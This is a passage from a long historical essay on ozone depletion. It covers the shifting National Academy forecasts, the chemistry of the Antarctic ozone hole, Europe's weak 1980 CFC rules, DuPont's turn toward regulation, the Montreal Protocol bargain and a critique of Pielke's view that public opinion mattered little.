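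The *Monitor* thought that all the scientists involved would call the evidence unclear, and that they disagreed about whether to act before it became clearer. This was true of Lovelock and most of the Academy's critics, though Richard Scorer, the professor who toured the United States for the aerosol companies, rejected the theory itself. Pittle, the CPSC commissioner, had objected to the Academy giving advice on whether to act before the evidence became clearer.

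Slovic and his colleagues opposed leaving such decisions to experts alone, partly because managing most hazards depends on the cooperation of ordinary people, who must "agree to do without some things and accept substitutes for others". They were writing about hazards in general, but American shoppers had recently given up spray deodorants for substitutes.

### Ratings after the ban

The public may have lost interest in ozone sooner than the scientists did. *The Parrot and the Igloo Notes* quotes the journalist Paul Brodeur, who wrote in *The New Yorker* that public concern "virtually disappeared" once the rules on sprays had passed. Most Americans, he wrote, believed that the country had averted whatever calamity was in store. This is one reporter's impression, but it is plausible, since the ban had dealt with the sprays that people kept at home. Refrigerators and air conditioners still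 released CFCs, and CFC production was growing again outside the United States.

Surveys in later decades compared experts and lay people more directly. In 1987 a group of EPA experts judged 31 environmental problems and put indoor radon, a radioactive gas, and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top. In Roper polls from about the same time, the public was most concerned about chemical waste and water pollution, and much less concerned about indoor air, as Bostrom notes in *Risk Perceptions*. The two groups' priorities clearly differed, but the gap may not extend to every hazard on the list.

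For ozone there is a closer comparison. Project Learning Tree's *Perceived Risk for 24 Activities*, a classroom handout, reprints scores from Michael Slimak's 2003 doctoral dissertation at George Mason University. Slimak and Dietz (2006), in *Personal Values, Beliefs, and Ecological Risk Perception*, published the study in a journal. In the summer of 2002 they had posted a questionnaire to a random sample of the American public and to selected risk professionals at the EPA. The handout gives answers from 291 members of the public and 148 professionals, who rated 24 ecological risks from 1 to 5:

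| Risk | Public: score (rank) | EPA professionals: score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion | 3.80 (9th) | 3.97 (6th) |
| Global warming | 3.78 (10th) | 4.36 (3rd) |
| Hazardous waste sites | 4.32 (1st) | 3.35 (19th) |

The two groups differed significantly on 13 of the 24 risks, but not on ozone depletion. The 0.17-point difference there could easily be due to chance, and it was small even if real.

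The result cannot be projected back to 1976, because by 2002 the public had heard about the ozone layer for nearly three decades and governments had agreed to phase out CFCs worldwide. The professionals were also regulators' risk specialists, as in the Oregon study, rather than atmospheric chemists. But the survey is evidence against the idea that lay people cannot take a slow, invisible hazard as seriously as experts do. Slimak and Dietz found that the professionals were generally more concerned than the public about long-term damage to whole ecosystems, but the two groups nearly agreed about ozone depletion, which is damage of that kind. The two groups were 0.58 points apart on global warming, which is just as slow and hard to see, so something other than slowness must have kept the public's concern about it lower.

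## How well did the predictions hold up?

In May 1985, more than six years after the American ban on CFC sprays took effect, British researchers reported that a large part of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. No model had forecast this loss, and the Academy's estimate of the danger from CFCs had fallen to its lowest level the year before.

The chemistry that Molina and Rowland described held up much better than the percentages of ozone loss that modellers calculated from it, so whether the alarm of 1974 was justified depends on which prediction one checks.

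### From 7 percent to 16, and down to 3

The Academy returned to the question in 1979, 1982 and 1984. The estimates below are all steady-state losses:

| Year | Estimate by | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Crutzen | About 10% |
| 1975 | Rowland | 7–13% |
| 1976 | Academy | About 7% |
| 1979 | Academy | About 16% |
| 1982 | Academy | 5–9% |
| 1984 | Academy | 2–4% |

*New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) gave the 1979 estimate of ozone loss as 16.5 percent, with half expected within 30 years. Harold Schiff, the chemist who later described the industry's campaign, headed the panel. *Resources* gave a range of 11 to 16 percent and suggested that skin cancer rates might rise by half. A British government report from about the same time called such estimates doubtful because scientists still understood little about ozone depletion.

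The jump in 1979 came mainly from one reaction, between nitric oxide and a fragment of water called HO₂:

HO₂ + NO → OH + NO₂

In 1977 laboratory researchers found that the reaction between hydroperoxyl (HO2) and nitric oxide (NO) ran more than ten times faster than modellers had assumed. This meant that the stratosphere contained more hydroxyl (OH), which frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, than they had thought. The same correction made supersonic aircraft look harmless, or even good for the ozone layer.

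Around 1980, new measurements showed that hydroxyl reacted faster with nitric acid and a related compound than scientists had thought. That left less hydroxyl to free the chlorine, so the predicted ozone loss from CFCs fell, and the aircraft once again appeared to destroy ozone. Further revisions to the reaction rates lowered the predicted loss from CFCs to 2 to 4 percent by 1984.

Changes in emissions explain little of this. World output of CFC-11 and CFC-12 fell by 12 percent between 1973 and 1978. If ozone loss is roughly proportional to emissions, that would lower a forecast loss of 16.5 percent only to about 14.5 percent.

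Assumptions about other gases mattered more. *Model Predictions*, a chapter of a 1985 international assessment, lists the disturbances that modellers had studied in turn, starting with aircraft and CFCs and later including nitrous oxide from fertilisers. Methane ties up chlorine as hydrogen chloride, and carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. These effects probably explain why the Academy had concluded by 1984, as Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992) reports, that total ozone might increase. The 2 to 4 percent figure is for CFCs alone.

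The central estimates "fluctuated wildly", as *Reason* wrote of the predictions, but every later estimate in the table lies within the range of 2 to 20 percent that the Academy gave in 1976. Given the chemistry then in the models, that range fairly reflected the uncertainty about the eventual global average.

The Academy was too optimistic about how soon it could narrow the range of its estimates of ozone loss. It had advised the government to wait up to two years for better measurements, but three years later its best estimate had more than doubled. The case for a ban would have looked stronger if the government had waited until 1979, but much weaker if it had waited until 1984, a year before the Antarctic ozone hole was reported.

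### The hole over Antarctica

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey made the discovery with a Dobson spectrophotometer, an instrument that staff at the Halley Bay station had used since the 1950s to measure the amount of ozone overhead. It compares two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one that ozone absorbs strongly and one that it absorbs weakly. Scientists express the result in Dobson units. A hundred units of ozone would form a layer 1 millimetre thick at sea-level pressure.

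In the 1960s, ozone over Halley Bay averaged about 300 units in October, the middle of the southern spring. By 1984 it had fallen by roughly 40 percent, to below 200. The researchers at first suspected their instrument and held back the results. According to a timeline from the University at Albany, Shigeru Chubachi had also measured low ozone in October 1982 at Syowa, a Japanese station, and reported it at a conference in Greece in September 1984. Satellite readings then confirmed the loss over an area the size of the continental United States.

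The ozone loss at Halley Bay had developed in about a decade, in one region and one season, whereas the forecasts had described a gradual thinning across the world over a century.

Yet the hole has little effect on the global average, which is what the Academy had estimated. If a hole covering 25 million square kilometres, about 5 percent of the earth's surface, removes 40 percent of the ozone there for two months, the global average for the year falls by only a third of 1 percent. A model could get the average nearly right and miss the hole entirely. The Academy's 1982 report included a complaint, in an appendix, that researchers had concentrated too narrowly on the total amount of ozone and neglected shifts between altitudes and latitudes. The complaint was about effects on climate, but it would also have been useful to anyone studying the poles.

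Few people live under the ozone hole, but when it breaks up in late spring, ozone-poor air drifts towards South America, Australia and New Zealand.

### How clouds free the chlorine

The models would not have predicted the hole even if they had included Antarctica. In the cycle that Molina and Rowland described, ClO must react with a free oxygen atom to release its chlorine. These atoms are scarce in the lower stratosphere over Antarctica, where the spring sun is barely above the horizon. Most of the chlorine there should also have been bound in hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which do not destroy ozone.

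The missing piece was a surface. During the polar night, a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex cuts off the air over Antarctica, which cools to about −80°C. Thin clouds form, although the stratosphere is usually too dry for them. In 1986 Susan Solomon and three colleagues, one of them Rowland, proposed that the two harmless compounds react with each other on the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

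The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles. Many of these sink, taking with them the nitrogen that could have turned ClO back into chlorine nitrate. Little more happens until the sun returns and splits the gas into chlorine atoms. Luisa and Mario Molina then found a cycle that needs no free oxygen atoms, because two ClO molecules combine and sunlight breaks up the pair:

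2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

ClO + ClO + M → Cl₂O₂ + M

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂

Together these steps turn two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules and free both chlorine atoms to react again. The destruction continues until the air warms, the clouds evaporate and the vortex breaks up. The Arctic is usually warmer and its vortex less stable, so ozone losses there are smaller.

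Other researchers blamed winds that lifted ozone-poor air from below, or nitrogen oxides formed during a period of high solar activity. Measuring chlorine monoxide (ClO) could test these explanations, since only the chlorine theory required a large amount of it. In September 1987 scientists flew a high-altitude NASA aircraft from southern Chile into the ozone hole and found that ClO rose steeply at the edge, where ozone fell.

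Chlorine nitrate, which seemed in 1976 to protect the ozone layer, turned out to be one of two compounds that react on polar stratospheric clouds to release chlorine.

Surfaces also matter outside the polar regions, because a thin haze of sulphate droplets surrounds the whole earth. *Future Cl-Br Loading and Ozone Depletion*, a chapter of the 1991 international assessment, reported that most models now included reactions on these droplets and called this a major advance. The new models did well. The chapter forecast that chlorine and bromine, another element that destroys ozone, would peak in the late 1990s and that ozone loss would be greatest in about 2000. The largest ozone hole on record formed in September 2000, although the weather partly determined the exact year.

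The gas reactions originally proposed also turned out to be real. They were predicted to do the most damage at around 40 kilometres, and satellite measurements showed that ozone there fell in the 1980s and 1990s. Steinbrecht (2026), in *State of the Climate in 2025*, still tracks ozone at that altitude as a measure of recovery.

### A world without controls

The steady-state forecasts were never fully tested, because governments cut emissions before the predicted ozone losses could develop. Modellers have instead calculated what would have happened without those cuts.

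The best-known simulation of a world without CFC regulation is *What would have happened to the ozone layer if chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had not been regulated?* (2009), by Paul Newman and colleagues. They assumed that production of CFCs and similar chemicals grew by 3 percent a year, which doubles it about every 23 years. Their model calculated chemistry, temperature and winds together, so ozone loss could change the weather, which in turn affected further loss. In the simulation, the world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 compared with 1980, and 67 percent by 2065. The ultraviolet light that causes sunburn more than doubled in summer at northern middle latitudes.

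In the simulation, ozone in the tropical lower stratosphere held steady until about 2053, then almost vanished within five years. Changes in atmospheric circulation had cooled the air enough to start the kind of ozone-destroying reactions seen over Antarctica.

The 67 percent figure is much more an illustration than a forecast. It assumes that companies would keep increasing production for decades while the damage became obvious to everybody, but governments would surely have stepped in. The figure for 2020 rests on a less extreme assumption and is still far above the Academy's 2 to 4 percent. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because Newman's group let emissions grow and the Academy held them constant. But the Academy's assumption was a convenient way to compare models, and CFC production had grown by about 10 percent a year before the warning.

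In 2015, Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated how much ozone damage controls had already prevented. They ran a model with the actual weather of recent years and uncontrolled emissions. The Antarctic hole would have been 40 percent larger by 2013, and the unusually cold Arctic winter of 2011 would have produced a deep hole in the north. At the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, where far more people live, ozone loss would have more than doubled to about 15 percent. Because the calculation stops in 2013, it depends less on guesses about how industry would have grown than longer projections do, so it is better evidence that controls were worth having.

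### What the 1978 ban contributed

Both studies describe a world without any controls. Most of the difference between that world and the real one comes from the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which governments later tightened. The American ban on sprays contributed much less.

In 1977, the last full year before the ban, American sprays released about 300 million pounds of CFCs, while the world produced 1,551 million pounds of the two main gases. By this rough calculation, the ban removed at most a fifth of the world's supply. Counting from 1973 raises the share to nearly a third, but that includes reductions that shoppers and companies had made before the ban.

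Molina and Rowland estimated that the amount of CFCs in the air would eventually reach 10 to 30 times its early-1970s level. Cutting emissions by a fifth would lower that to between 8 and 24 times. If production outside the ban then grew by 3 percent a year, it would make up for the missing fifth in seven or eight years. According to the Albany timeline, the CFC market did expand again in the 1980s.

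The ban mainly delayed the buildup of CFCs. If American sprays had otherwise continued at their 1977 level, it kept about 2.7 billion pounds of CFCs out of the air between 1979 and 1987, or a little under two years of world production. This reduction was worth the small inconvenience of switching deodorants, but it could not prevent the ozone hole, which was already developing when the ban took effect. By contrast, the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the Montreal Protocol, reported in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

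### The ozone layer in 2026

The ozone layer is recovering slowly, and the weather can hide the improvement for a year or more. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA, 2026) ranked the 2026 Antarctic hole as the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. It averaged 25 million square kilometres between early September and mid-October because an unusually strong polar vortex kept a large area cold. Newman estimated that it could have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had held as much chlorine and bromine as in 2000.

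The 2026 ozone hole was shallower than the worst on record. The lowest reading over the South Pole was 105 Dobson units, compared with a record of 92 in October 2006 (CIRES, *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record*, 2026). The 2025 hole was one of the weakest in decades. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) put the peak amount of missing ozone in 2025 at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010.

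The size of the ozone hole varies naturally from year to year, so a run of small holes could be luck. In *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (2025), Peidong Wang, Susan Solomon and colleagues checked this by examining the pattern of recovery. Falling chlorine should raise ozone more at some heights and in some months than in others, while natural variation should produce different patterns. They found the pattern expected from falling chlorine in satellite data from 2005 onwards, which is strong evidence that the controls are responsible.

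WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that the 2022 international assessment projected a return of ozone to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The executive summary of the next assessment has been published, and the full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

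Recovery could be delayed beyond those dates. The treaty lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as feedstock, the raw material for other products, because its negotiators assumed that only 0.5 percent would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at 3.6 percent. If leakage continues at that rate instead of 0.5 percent, the ozone layer will recover about seven years later, in 2073 rather than 2066, according to MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years*. These dates come from a separate calculation and do not replace those of the 2022 assessment. Still, the delay shows that forecasts of recovery depend on assumptions about emissions, as forecasts of ozone loss did.

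### Reading a falling forecast

By 1984, ten years of research had lowered the published estimates of the danger by more than half, and a critic of the ban could have cited this. The estimates had fallen because chemists corrected the rates of reactions that were already in the models. Those corrections did not account for reactions that the models left out, so the lower estimates could still understate the danger.

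The Academy had seen part of the problem in 1976, when it listed unidentified reactions among the reasons for its wide range. But that range was for the global average, so it could not express the chance of a severe ozone loss in one place.

Factors left out of a model do not always make the outcome worse than predicted. Modellers changed their minds twice about whether supersonic aircraft would destroy ozone or add to it, and by about 1980 the fear that nitrogen fertilisers would do serious damage had faded. Nobody supported the ban in 1978 because of Antarctica, so the ozone hole there is not evidence of foresight by the ban's supporters.

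A better defence of the ban is the agencies' own argument that a mistaken ban would do people little harm, while the damage from waiting could last for decades. This was a good reason to act on an uncertain estimate of ozone loss in 1976, and it was still a good reason in 1984, when the estimate was low.

The evidence for the mechanism also deserved more weight than the latest estimate of eventual ozone loss. That estimate rose to 16 percent and then fell to about 3 percent, but none of the revisions cast doubt on the 1975 balloon measurements.

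## What did scientists achieve where public pressure was weak?

Every industrial country had access to the 1970s forecasts of ozone loss. The United States, Canada, Sweden and Norway responded by banning most CFC sprays, while Britain, France and Japan did much less. The American government then stopped adding restrictions, although the National Academy of Sciences had just raised its estimate of eventual ozone loss to about 16 percent.

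Comparing countries, and then decades within the United States, gives some idea of how much expert advice could achieve with little public pressure. Neither comparison isolates the effect of public concern, because other factors varied too.

### The same forecasts in other capitals

In June 1975, soon after the IMOS task force reported, a British member of parliament asked whether the government would ban CFC sprays. The minister, Denis Howell, replied that officials were already carrying out an appraisal and would consider action afterwards, according to Hansard (1975), the official record of Parliament. More than four years later, Britain still had no binding limit on CFCs.

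*International Regime Formation*, Ian Rowlands's doctoral thesis in international relations at the London School of Economics, gives the fullest comparison of the governments. (Rowlands is not the chemist Sherwood Rowland.) He argues that each government weighed the ozone loss it expected to prevent against the cost to its own economy, and that they reached different results. He shows this in some detail for Britain and France, but only speculates that Canada, Sweden and Norway reasoned the same way.

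| Country | CFC industry in the mid-1970s | Sprays per person, 1970–75 and 1975–80 | Policy by 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 44% of reported world output | 12.6, then 9.7 | Ban |
| Canada | About 2.5% | 7.3, then 5.9 | Ban |
| Sweden | Minor | 3.5, then 2.4 | Ban |
| West Germany | Major | 6.4, then 6.6 | Cut CFC use in sprays, pressed for European rules |
| France | Major | 4.6, then 3.8 | Resisted strong European rules |
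| Britain | Major | 6.7, then 9.6 | Resisted strong European rules |

The size of each country's CFC industry partly explains which countries restricted sprays, since Canada and the Nordic countries had little to lose. It cannot explain why the United States banned them, because the US industry was the largest.

European makers depended more heavily on sprays than American ones. In 1976, 73 percent of the CFC-11 and CFC-12 sold in the European Community (later the European Union) went into sprays, compared with 48 percent in the United States. Johnson Wax also used CFCs in a larger share of its British sprays (20 percent) than its American ones (less than 5 percent), and Rowlands reports that the company's 1975 announcement did not cover Britain.

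Europe also exported a larger share of its CFCs. British exports were worth £70 million in 1975, and Howell warned that a ban on sprays could mean "a considerable loss to our balance of payments". This was a more serious objection than the cost of converting hair sprays, because British fillers could switch to cheap hydrocarbons, but that would not replace chemical companies' foreign sales of CFCs.

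Rowlands adds that European factories ran at only about two thirds of capacity, so cuts would have pushed them into losses sooner than American ones. This argument is less convincing, because American makers also had too many factories once their spray business shrank.

British and French officials had another reason to be suspicious, because the United States had recently restricted landings by Concorde, their supersonic airliner, after a dispute partly about ozone. Some thought the alarm about CFCs was another attempt to harm the Concorde programme.

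Legal powers also differed, but this explains less than it seems to. The Community's governments had to agree unanimously, so Britain and France could block a common rule. That requirement did not stop either country from adopting its own ban on CFC sprays, as Denmark did in 1984.

Scientific advice also differed somewhat between countries, so a government that wanted to follow the experts still had to choose among them. British researchers worked from the same chemistry as the Americans, but government-sponsored work in Britain put more weight on the uncertainties. In October 1979 the environment department recommended only a limited cut in CFC use in sprays. The following month the American Academy published its estimate of 16 percent.

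European officials tended to think that the Americans were acting on emotion, and Rowlands concludes that public opinion had little effect in Europe until much later. The spray sales figures fit this conclusion for Britain, where people bought more cans, but not for France, where they bought fewer. Polls that asked people in each country the same questions in the 1970s would be better evidence, since sales also depend on prices and habits.

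Public concern and industrial cost were linked. In 1973, before the warning, sprays produced 72 percent of American emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12. Their share of sales was lower, because refrigerators hold their gas for years, but the American industry had probably depended on sprays much more than the 48 percent figure for 1976 suggests. CFCs propelled 50 percent of American sprays in 1974 and only 29 percent in 1977, according to a magazine report that Rowlands cites. The 1977 figure is slightly below the agencies' estimate of a third to a half.

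American shoppers and brands had already made much of the switch away from CFC sprays by the time their government wrote its rule. British ministers faced higher costs partly because much of that switch still had to be made in Britain.

### What Europe agreed in 1980

The Community's first steps were voluntary. In May 1978 its governments passed a resolution that called for more research on alternatives in sprays and foam, less leakage from equipment and no growth in production capacity, as European Commission (1979) set out when it proposed binding rules. In March 1980 the governments adopted a decision with two requirements, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(1979)242* (1980) reproduces:

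- Companies could not increase their capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12.
- By the end of 1981, companies had to use at least 30 percent less of the two gases in filling spray cans than in 1976.

Neither requirement was demanding. European factories were producing at about two thirds of their capacity, so output could have risen by half without breaking the first rule. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator at the later ozone talks, pointed out that European use of CFCs in sprays had already fallen by more than 28 percent since 1976, mainly because of action in West Germany. To meet the second requirement, 70 percent of the 1976 level, Europe had to cut its remaining use by less than 3 percent.

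The British government did not want to go further. A minister told Parliament in December 1979 that there were no other Community plans to reduce CFCs (Hansard, 1979). When a member asked in June 1980 about limiting nonessential uses, after a new report from the government's advisers on the stratosphere, the minister only described the European decision (Hansard, 1980).

The European Commission (1981) expected the Community to beat the 30 percent target. The governments renewed the measures in 1982, after the Commission had proposed a stricter definition of capacity and a rule that CFC use in sprays should not rise again. A later Community regulation (EUR-Lex) described the controls of the early 1980s as "of limited effect".

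The decision still limited new factories and discouraged companies from returning to CFC sprays. With little public pressure in Britain or France, scientists had persuaded their governments to treat the hypothesis as a reason for caution, but only when caution required almost no sacrifice.

### After the American ban

American regulators had planned to regulate refrigeration, foam and other uses after sprays, but few people were taking part by then. In its final rule of March 1978, the FDA counted 34 general comments on the proposed spray ban, 27 of them in favour. A copy of the rule is in the Reagan Library's *Stratospheric Ozone I (4 of 8)*.

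In 1980 the EPA proposed extending regulation to the other uses and eventually ending CFCs altogether. That spring, at an international meeting, it described the bans and the European decision as "first steps" and said more were needed (EPA's *Statement at International Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*).

The proposal never became a rule. In September 1980, with DuPont's help, CFC makers and the industries that used the gases formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to oppose it. The Alliance said that 260,000 businesses used CFCs, most of them small, and that most uses had no substitute. Its case was more persuasive than the industry's defence of sprays had been, because it was largely true. Studies for the EPA between 1978 and 1982 found potential substitutes for only a third of CFC applications.

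Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November and generally opposed new regulation. His administration required a cost–benefit analysis for every major rule, which was difficult for CFC rules because nobody had put a reliable value on the ozone layer. Anne Gorsuch, his first head of the EPA, dismissed ozone depletion as another environmental scare. A recession also made any threat to jobs more alarming.

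The stall began before estimates of ozone loss fell. The Academy did not lower its 16 percent figure, the most alarming official forecast of the period, until 1982, and the government had that forecast for more than a year without taking further action. The lower estimates later gave the administration a scientific reason for inaction.

It is harder to say how much the loss of public attention contributed. Maxwell and Briscoe think that once the sprays had gone, interest had faded so much that the industry hardly needed a lobby. Even a worried public would have had trouble repeating what it did in 1975. Shoppers could replace a spray deodorant with a roll-on, but few knew which gas had blown the foam in their sofa, and none could buy a CFC-free refrigerator.

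CFC use then recovered as growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam more than made up for the lost sprays, and American and world production passed their pre-ban levels in 1984, according to Monotonous Menagerie's *Edward A. Parson. 1993. Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2011), a blog's summary of a policy scholar's history. European officials had correctly argued that banning one use would bring only temporary relief.

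The search for substitutes rose and fell with the threat of regulation. DuPont spent about $70 million on it in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, a study of corporate influence on the ozone treaties. The British maker ICI spent £5 million. Both companies stopped in the early 1980s, when it seemed that customers would still be allowed to buy cheap CFCs. Donald Strobach, a DuPont manager, later asked what good a substitute was "if no one will buy it."

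### A treaty without limits

Scientists and diplomats kept working on the problem during these years. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had organised a meeting of representatives from thirty-three countries in Washington in March 1977. A committee of experts then reviewed the evidence regularly. In a published decision in 1980, UNEP's governing council recognised the need for preventive measures "on a global scale".

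These efforts produced the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer in March 1985. Its members promised to cooperate in research and exchange information, but not to reduce CFCs. When Reagan asked the Senate to approve the convention that September, he explained that it could also serve as a framework for later agreements, called protocols, if countries decided they needed common rules.

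The negotiators had failed to agree on limits. The United States, Canada, the Nordic countries and Switzerland, known as the Toronto Group, wanted a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, while the Community preferred a cap on production. Each side proposed roughly what it had already done, so its plan would have cost it almost nothing but been expensive for the other side.

The Vienna conference is the clearest example of what experts could achieve when the public paid little attention. No environmental group attended, although several national delegations included people from industry. Governments accepted that the problem was real enough to study together but agreed to nothing more.

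That was still a considerable achievement for a danger nobody had yet observed. The convention also gave governments a starting point two months later, when British Antarctic Survey researchers reported the ozone hole.

### Why DuPont changed sides

In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, reviewed the forecasts for the company. The Academy's reassuring estimate of 2 to 4 percent had assumed constant emissions, but DuPont's figures showed that CFC use was growing again and would probably keep growing by several percent a year. In almost every scenario the two men tried, such growth led to significant ozone loss. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed.

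On 16 September 1986 the Alliance announced that it would support a "reasonable global limit" on the growth of CFCs. DuPont had worked for the change within the Alliance and waited for the group's announcement before making its own.

DuPont said it was following the science. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials, argue that it was also following its commercial interests. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned poor profits since the late 1970s, and large customers demanded discounts. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and making them would require difficult chemistry and factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so DuPont would have few competitors. But nobody would pay the higher price while CFCs were on sale. Only governments could create the market, by restricting CFCs everywhere at once.

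Suppose DuPont sold only a third as much gas as before, at five times the price. Its revenue would rise by about two thirds. The customers would hardly notice, because the gas was a tiny part of what they were selling. If a $600 refrigerator contained $1 worth of CFCs, a substitute at ten times the price would raise the cost of the refrigerator by 1.5 percent. (The refrigerator figures are only an illustration.)

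The argument explains well why DuPont accepted regulation, and why it wanted an international treaty rather than American rules that would not bind its European rivals. It explains the timing less well. Profits had been poor for years, and in 1980 DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a, one of the most promising substitutes. If the prospect of selling HFC-134a had been enough to win DuPont's support, the company could have asked for regulation then, but it formed a lobby against regulation instead.

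By 1986, CFC production was growing, the ozone hole had brought back public attention, and a lawsuit by the NRDC had put the EPA under a court order to deal with CFC emissions. Steed and the Alliance's director thought that strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first. Rowlands adds that chemical companies worried about boycotts, and that people with skin cancer might one day sue them, as smokers had sued tobacco companies.

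DuPont had no substitute ready, since it had stopped its research around 1981 and restarted it only in 1986. European CFC makers suspected that it did have one and was using concern about the ozone layer to sell it. The new business did not turn out as DuPont had hoped. Electronics companies replaced the solvent CFC-113, one of its more profitable products, with water-based cleaning or with processes that needed no cleaning. Congress also taxed the extra profits that makers earned from CFCs as supplies shrank.

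DuPont probably went from opposing regulation to supporting it out of commercial interest, once it expected to be regulated anyway. It expected this because of scientists, a few environmental lawyers and a government that had started to take the subject seriously again.

### The bargain at Montreal

The Montreal Protocol opened for signature on 16 September 1987. Countries agreed to freeze their use of five CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it by 20 percent and, by 1999, by 50 percent.

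The 50 percent cut in CFC production came from bargaining rather than atmospheric science. It would only have slowed the buildup of chlorine in the atmosphere. EPA officials had said that stopping the buildup would require an immediate cut of 85 percent. They and the environmental groups wanted to end CFCs within ten years, while DuPont preferred 20 or 30.

Governments also adjusted the terms to suit those with the most to lose:

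- The strictest limits applied to consumption, which the treaty defined as production plus imports minus exports. European makers could therefore keep more of their export trade.
- The Soviet Union could finish two CFC plants that it was already building.
- Japan could cut some CFCs by more in order to keep more CFC-113, which its electronics industry used for cleaning.
- Members would restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, so companies could not escape the rules by moving production there.

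The Community gave way in stages. It feared the trade sanctions that the United States threatened in February 1987. A percentage cut was also relatively cheap for Europe. In 1988 sprays still accounted for 45 percent of European CFC use, compared with 4 percent in the United States, so Europeans could achieve most of a 50 percent cut by restricting sprays, as the Americans had done ten years earlier. The Americans had to cut their use in refrigerators, foam and solvents.

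Britain changed its position in the summer of 1987, only after ICI had dropped its opposition to further cuts. France's position also depended heavily on its main producer, Atochem, which opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

When the negotiators finished, scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone hole, and the aircraft flights that linked it to chlorine were still under way. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger even though it was not yet a scientific one. A hole in the sky was easier to picture and more frightening than a forecast of 3 percent. It also frightened scientists, because their models had not predicted it and could not explain it. Its political effect therefore cannot count purely as either public pressure or expert advice.

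Scientific findings influenced policy much faster after the treaty than before it. In March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. McFarland was the panel's only member from industry. Within a week DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, and in 1990 governments agreed to end production by 2000. By then DuPont was already committed to substitutes and governments had a treaty they could tighten, neither of which was true when a much more alarming forecast appeared in 1980.

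### How much did public opinion matter?

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, thinks that public opinion had very little to do with any of this. He made the case in *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, an essay in Dialogue Earth for the treaty's 25th anniversary, and summarised it on his blog in *The Real Lessons of Ozone Depletion* (Pielke, 2012). He was arguing against a popular story in which science became certain, the public demanded action, governments signed a treaty and industry then invented substitutes.

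Pielke's main evidence is a poll from December 1987 and January 1988, in which Americans ranked ozone depletion 14th of 28 environmental problems. Fewer than half expressed "serious concern" about it, and respondents worried more about contaminated tap water and farm runoff. Yet the United States had already signed the treaty and would soon ratify it. Pielke also cites an official history, according to which newspapers in four countries, including the United States and Britain, ran very few stories about ozone between 1977 and 1985. In his view, substitutes were decisive because they gave companies a reason to support regulation.

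The poll shows that governments can act on an environmental problem even when it is not a leading public worry. No mass movement demanded the Montreal Protocol, and the American negotiating position came mainly from officials, scientists and a few environmental groups. Pielke's account of the treaty is more accurate than the one he criticises.

But a ranking among other problems is a poor measure of pressure. Politicians and companies have to consider how people will react to a particular decision, and people can react strongly to a decision about something they rank 14th. In May 1987, some of Reagan's aides reportedly recommended sun lotion as the answer to ozone loss. A cartoonist promptly mocked Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, in a drawing that The Wilson Quarterly's *Learning Lessons* (1987) reprinted. One cartoon is weak evidence of public feeling, but it suggests that openly doing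 nothing would have been embarrassing. DuPont's concern for its reputation suggests the same.

The newspaper count helps Pielke's case even less. He describes 1977 to 1985 as the years when governments developed much of the policy. In those years the United States finished a ban it had announced in 1976, the Community adopted limits it had nearly met, and governments signed a convention that required no cuts. The proposal that would have gone further failed. Low attention and weak policy went together, although the change of president and the lack of substitutes would have made progress difficult in any case.

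Companies looked for substitutes only while they expected regulation, so technology did not lead in the way the essay's title implies. DuPont identified HFC-134a as a possible replacement in 1976, while Congress and the agencies were considering restrictions, and left it undeveloped when the threat passed. Pielke partly concedes this by quoting the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called the relationship between substitutes and regulation "a chicken-and-egg situation".

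His evidence on public attention also starts in 1977, so it leaves out the shoppers of 1975. Those shoppers, and the brands that feared losing them, had made the 1978 ban cheaper than it would have been in 1974. The collapse of the spray business also contributed to the thin profits that, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, helped make substitutes attractive to DuPont in 1986. If so, public pressure from the mid-1970s still had some influence on the 1987 treaty, at a time when ozone ranked only 14th.

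### Britain's boycott

British consumers became influential after their government had accepted the treaty. In 1988 the British branch of Friends of the Earth, an environmental group led by Jonathon Porritt, called on people to boycott CFC sprays. In March of that year a federation of European consumer groups threatened its own boycott unless companies changed their products faster.

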